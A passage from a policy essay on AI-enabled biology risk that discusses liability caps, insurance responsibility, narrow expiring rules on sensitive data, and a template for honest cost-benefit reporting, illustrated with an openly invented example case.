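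No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues accept that the law may have to cap liability. Under a similar arrangement in American nuclear law, operators buy private insurance and jointly cover more than $10 billion of further costs. In cases A and B, the tools cause expected harm of 0.0005 × $21 trillion, or $10.5 billion a year. If the law capped liability at $10 billion per epidemic, the expected payout would be only $5 million a year, about one two-thousandth of the harm. Capped insurance would encourage laboratories to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would hardly reflect the tail risk. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that regulators would remain essential for the most extreme dangers.

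An uncapped public charge could cause the opposite problem. Research worth $500 billion a year could easily cover a $10.5 billion charge, but in case A the charge would exceed the research's entire $10 billion value. Spreading it evenly over every project could then end work that the narrow rule would preserve. The charge has to fall on the projects that create the risk, so someone has to identify them.

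It is also unclear who should buy the insurance when AI tools are involved. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) that one company may supply the model, another the biological material, and a third the laboratory that runs the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do and the researcher knows what the project is for, but neither controls the experiment. An outbreak could also harm people in several countries, and some losses might appear only later. NTI wants insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to work out in advance which courts would decide claims and whose policies would pay them. Open models make this harder because their developers may not know who is using them.

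### Narrow rules with an end date

A narrow rule does less harm if the estimate behind it is wrong, because less research is at stake. If regulators could identify the $10 billion of research in case B that accounts for most of the risk, they could apply a rule like the one in case A to that research and leave the other 98% alone.

Researchers must be able to tell what such a rule covers. Bloomfield and colleagues want definitions based on the viral family, the trait that an experiment measures and the amount of data, so that local committees have little to interpret. An independent board would write the definitions and revise them regularly. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, whereas many US biosafety rules apply only to institutions with government grants. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive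 only results that had been checked. Congress would help pay for it so that small laboratories could comply.

Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the most dangerous data makes it safer to publish models, because attackers would lack the data needed to retrain them. If that is right, a narrow rule on data could replace a broader one on model weights.

An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again with newer evidence, and they can use break-even values to decide whether to review it sooner. The rule in case A remains worthwhile as long as it blocks at least 0.9% of the added risk. If it still blocks 35%, it remains worthwhile until the yearly research loss reaches $3.7 billion. Officials should therefore reconsider it if an open model becomes as capable as the restricted one, or if far more researchers abandon projects than expected. They should also review it immediately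 after a major outbreak.

When a restriction expires, dangerous data or model weights should not automatically become public, because nobody could recall them. A requirement to register or wait for approval can safely lapse by default, but publication should require a new decision.

### What an honest assessment reports

Governments can publish a range and change it as evidence improves. In 2010, US officials put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $23, within a range of $6 to $66, and three years later they raised the central value to about $36. An assessment of a restriction on a biological AI tool could do the same in a one-page template. Where nobody has an estimate, the analyst should leave the entry blank and give the value at which the decision would change. The examples in the template continue case A, with a few more invented details.

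| What to report | Example from case A |
|---|---|
| The exact rule, who has to comply, and what would happen without it | Vetted access to new data on a few viral families, for all laboratories; without the rule, the data would be public |
| How much research continues, waits, changes, moves or ends | 10% waits six months and 1% ends |
| How much researchers and attackers can do by other means | Researchers replace 60% of the abandoned work; attackers keep 65% of the added risk |
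| The yearly research loss, as a range and at several discount rates | $90 million, or up to $3 billion if the rule stops 30% of the research |
| The yearly risk that the tools add and the likely death toll, with medians and means | 0.05% and 2.5 million deaths, with no reliable range for the first |
| The break-even reduction in risk, and how it compares with published estimates | 4 in a million a year, which requires an added risk of at least 0.0012% |
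| The inputs that would reverse the decision | Research worth more than about $400 billion a year instead of $10 billion |
| The effect on defences against pandemics | The rule does net harm if the lost research would have prevented one in 5,700 natural pandemic deaths |
| What nobody can undo on either side | Publication of the data; deaths of patients who wait; the break-up of research teams |
| Who made each estimate, what interest they have in it, and what they kept secret | Separate teams for benefits and risks; details of possible attacks withheld |
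| When the rule expires and what would prompt an earlier review | Two years; an outbreak, an open equivalent, or a research loss above $1 billion a year |
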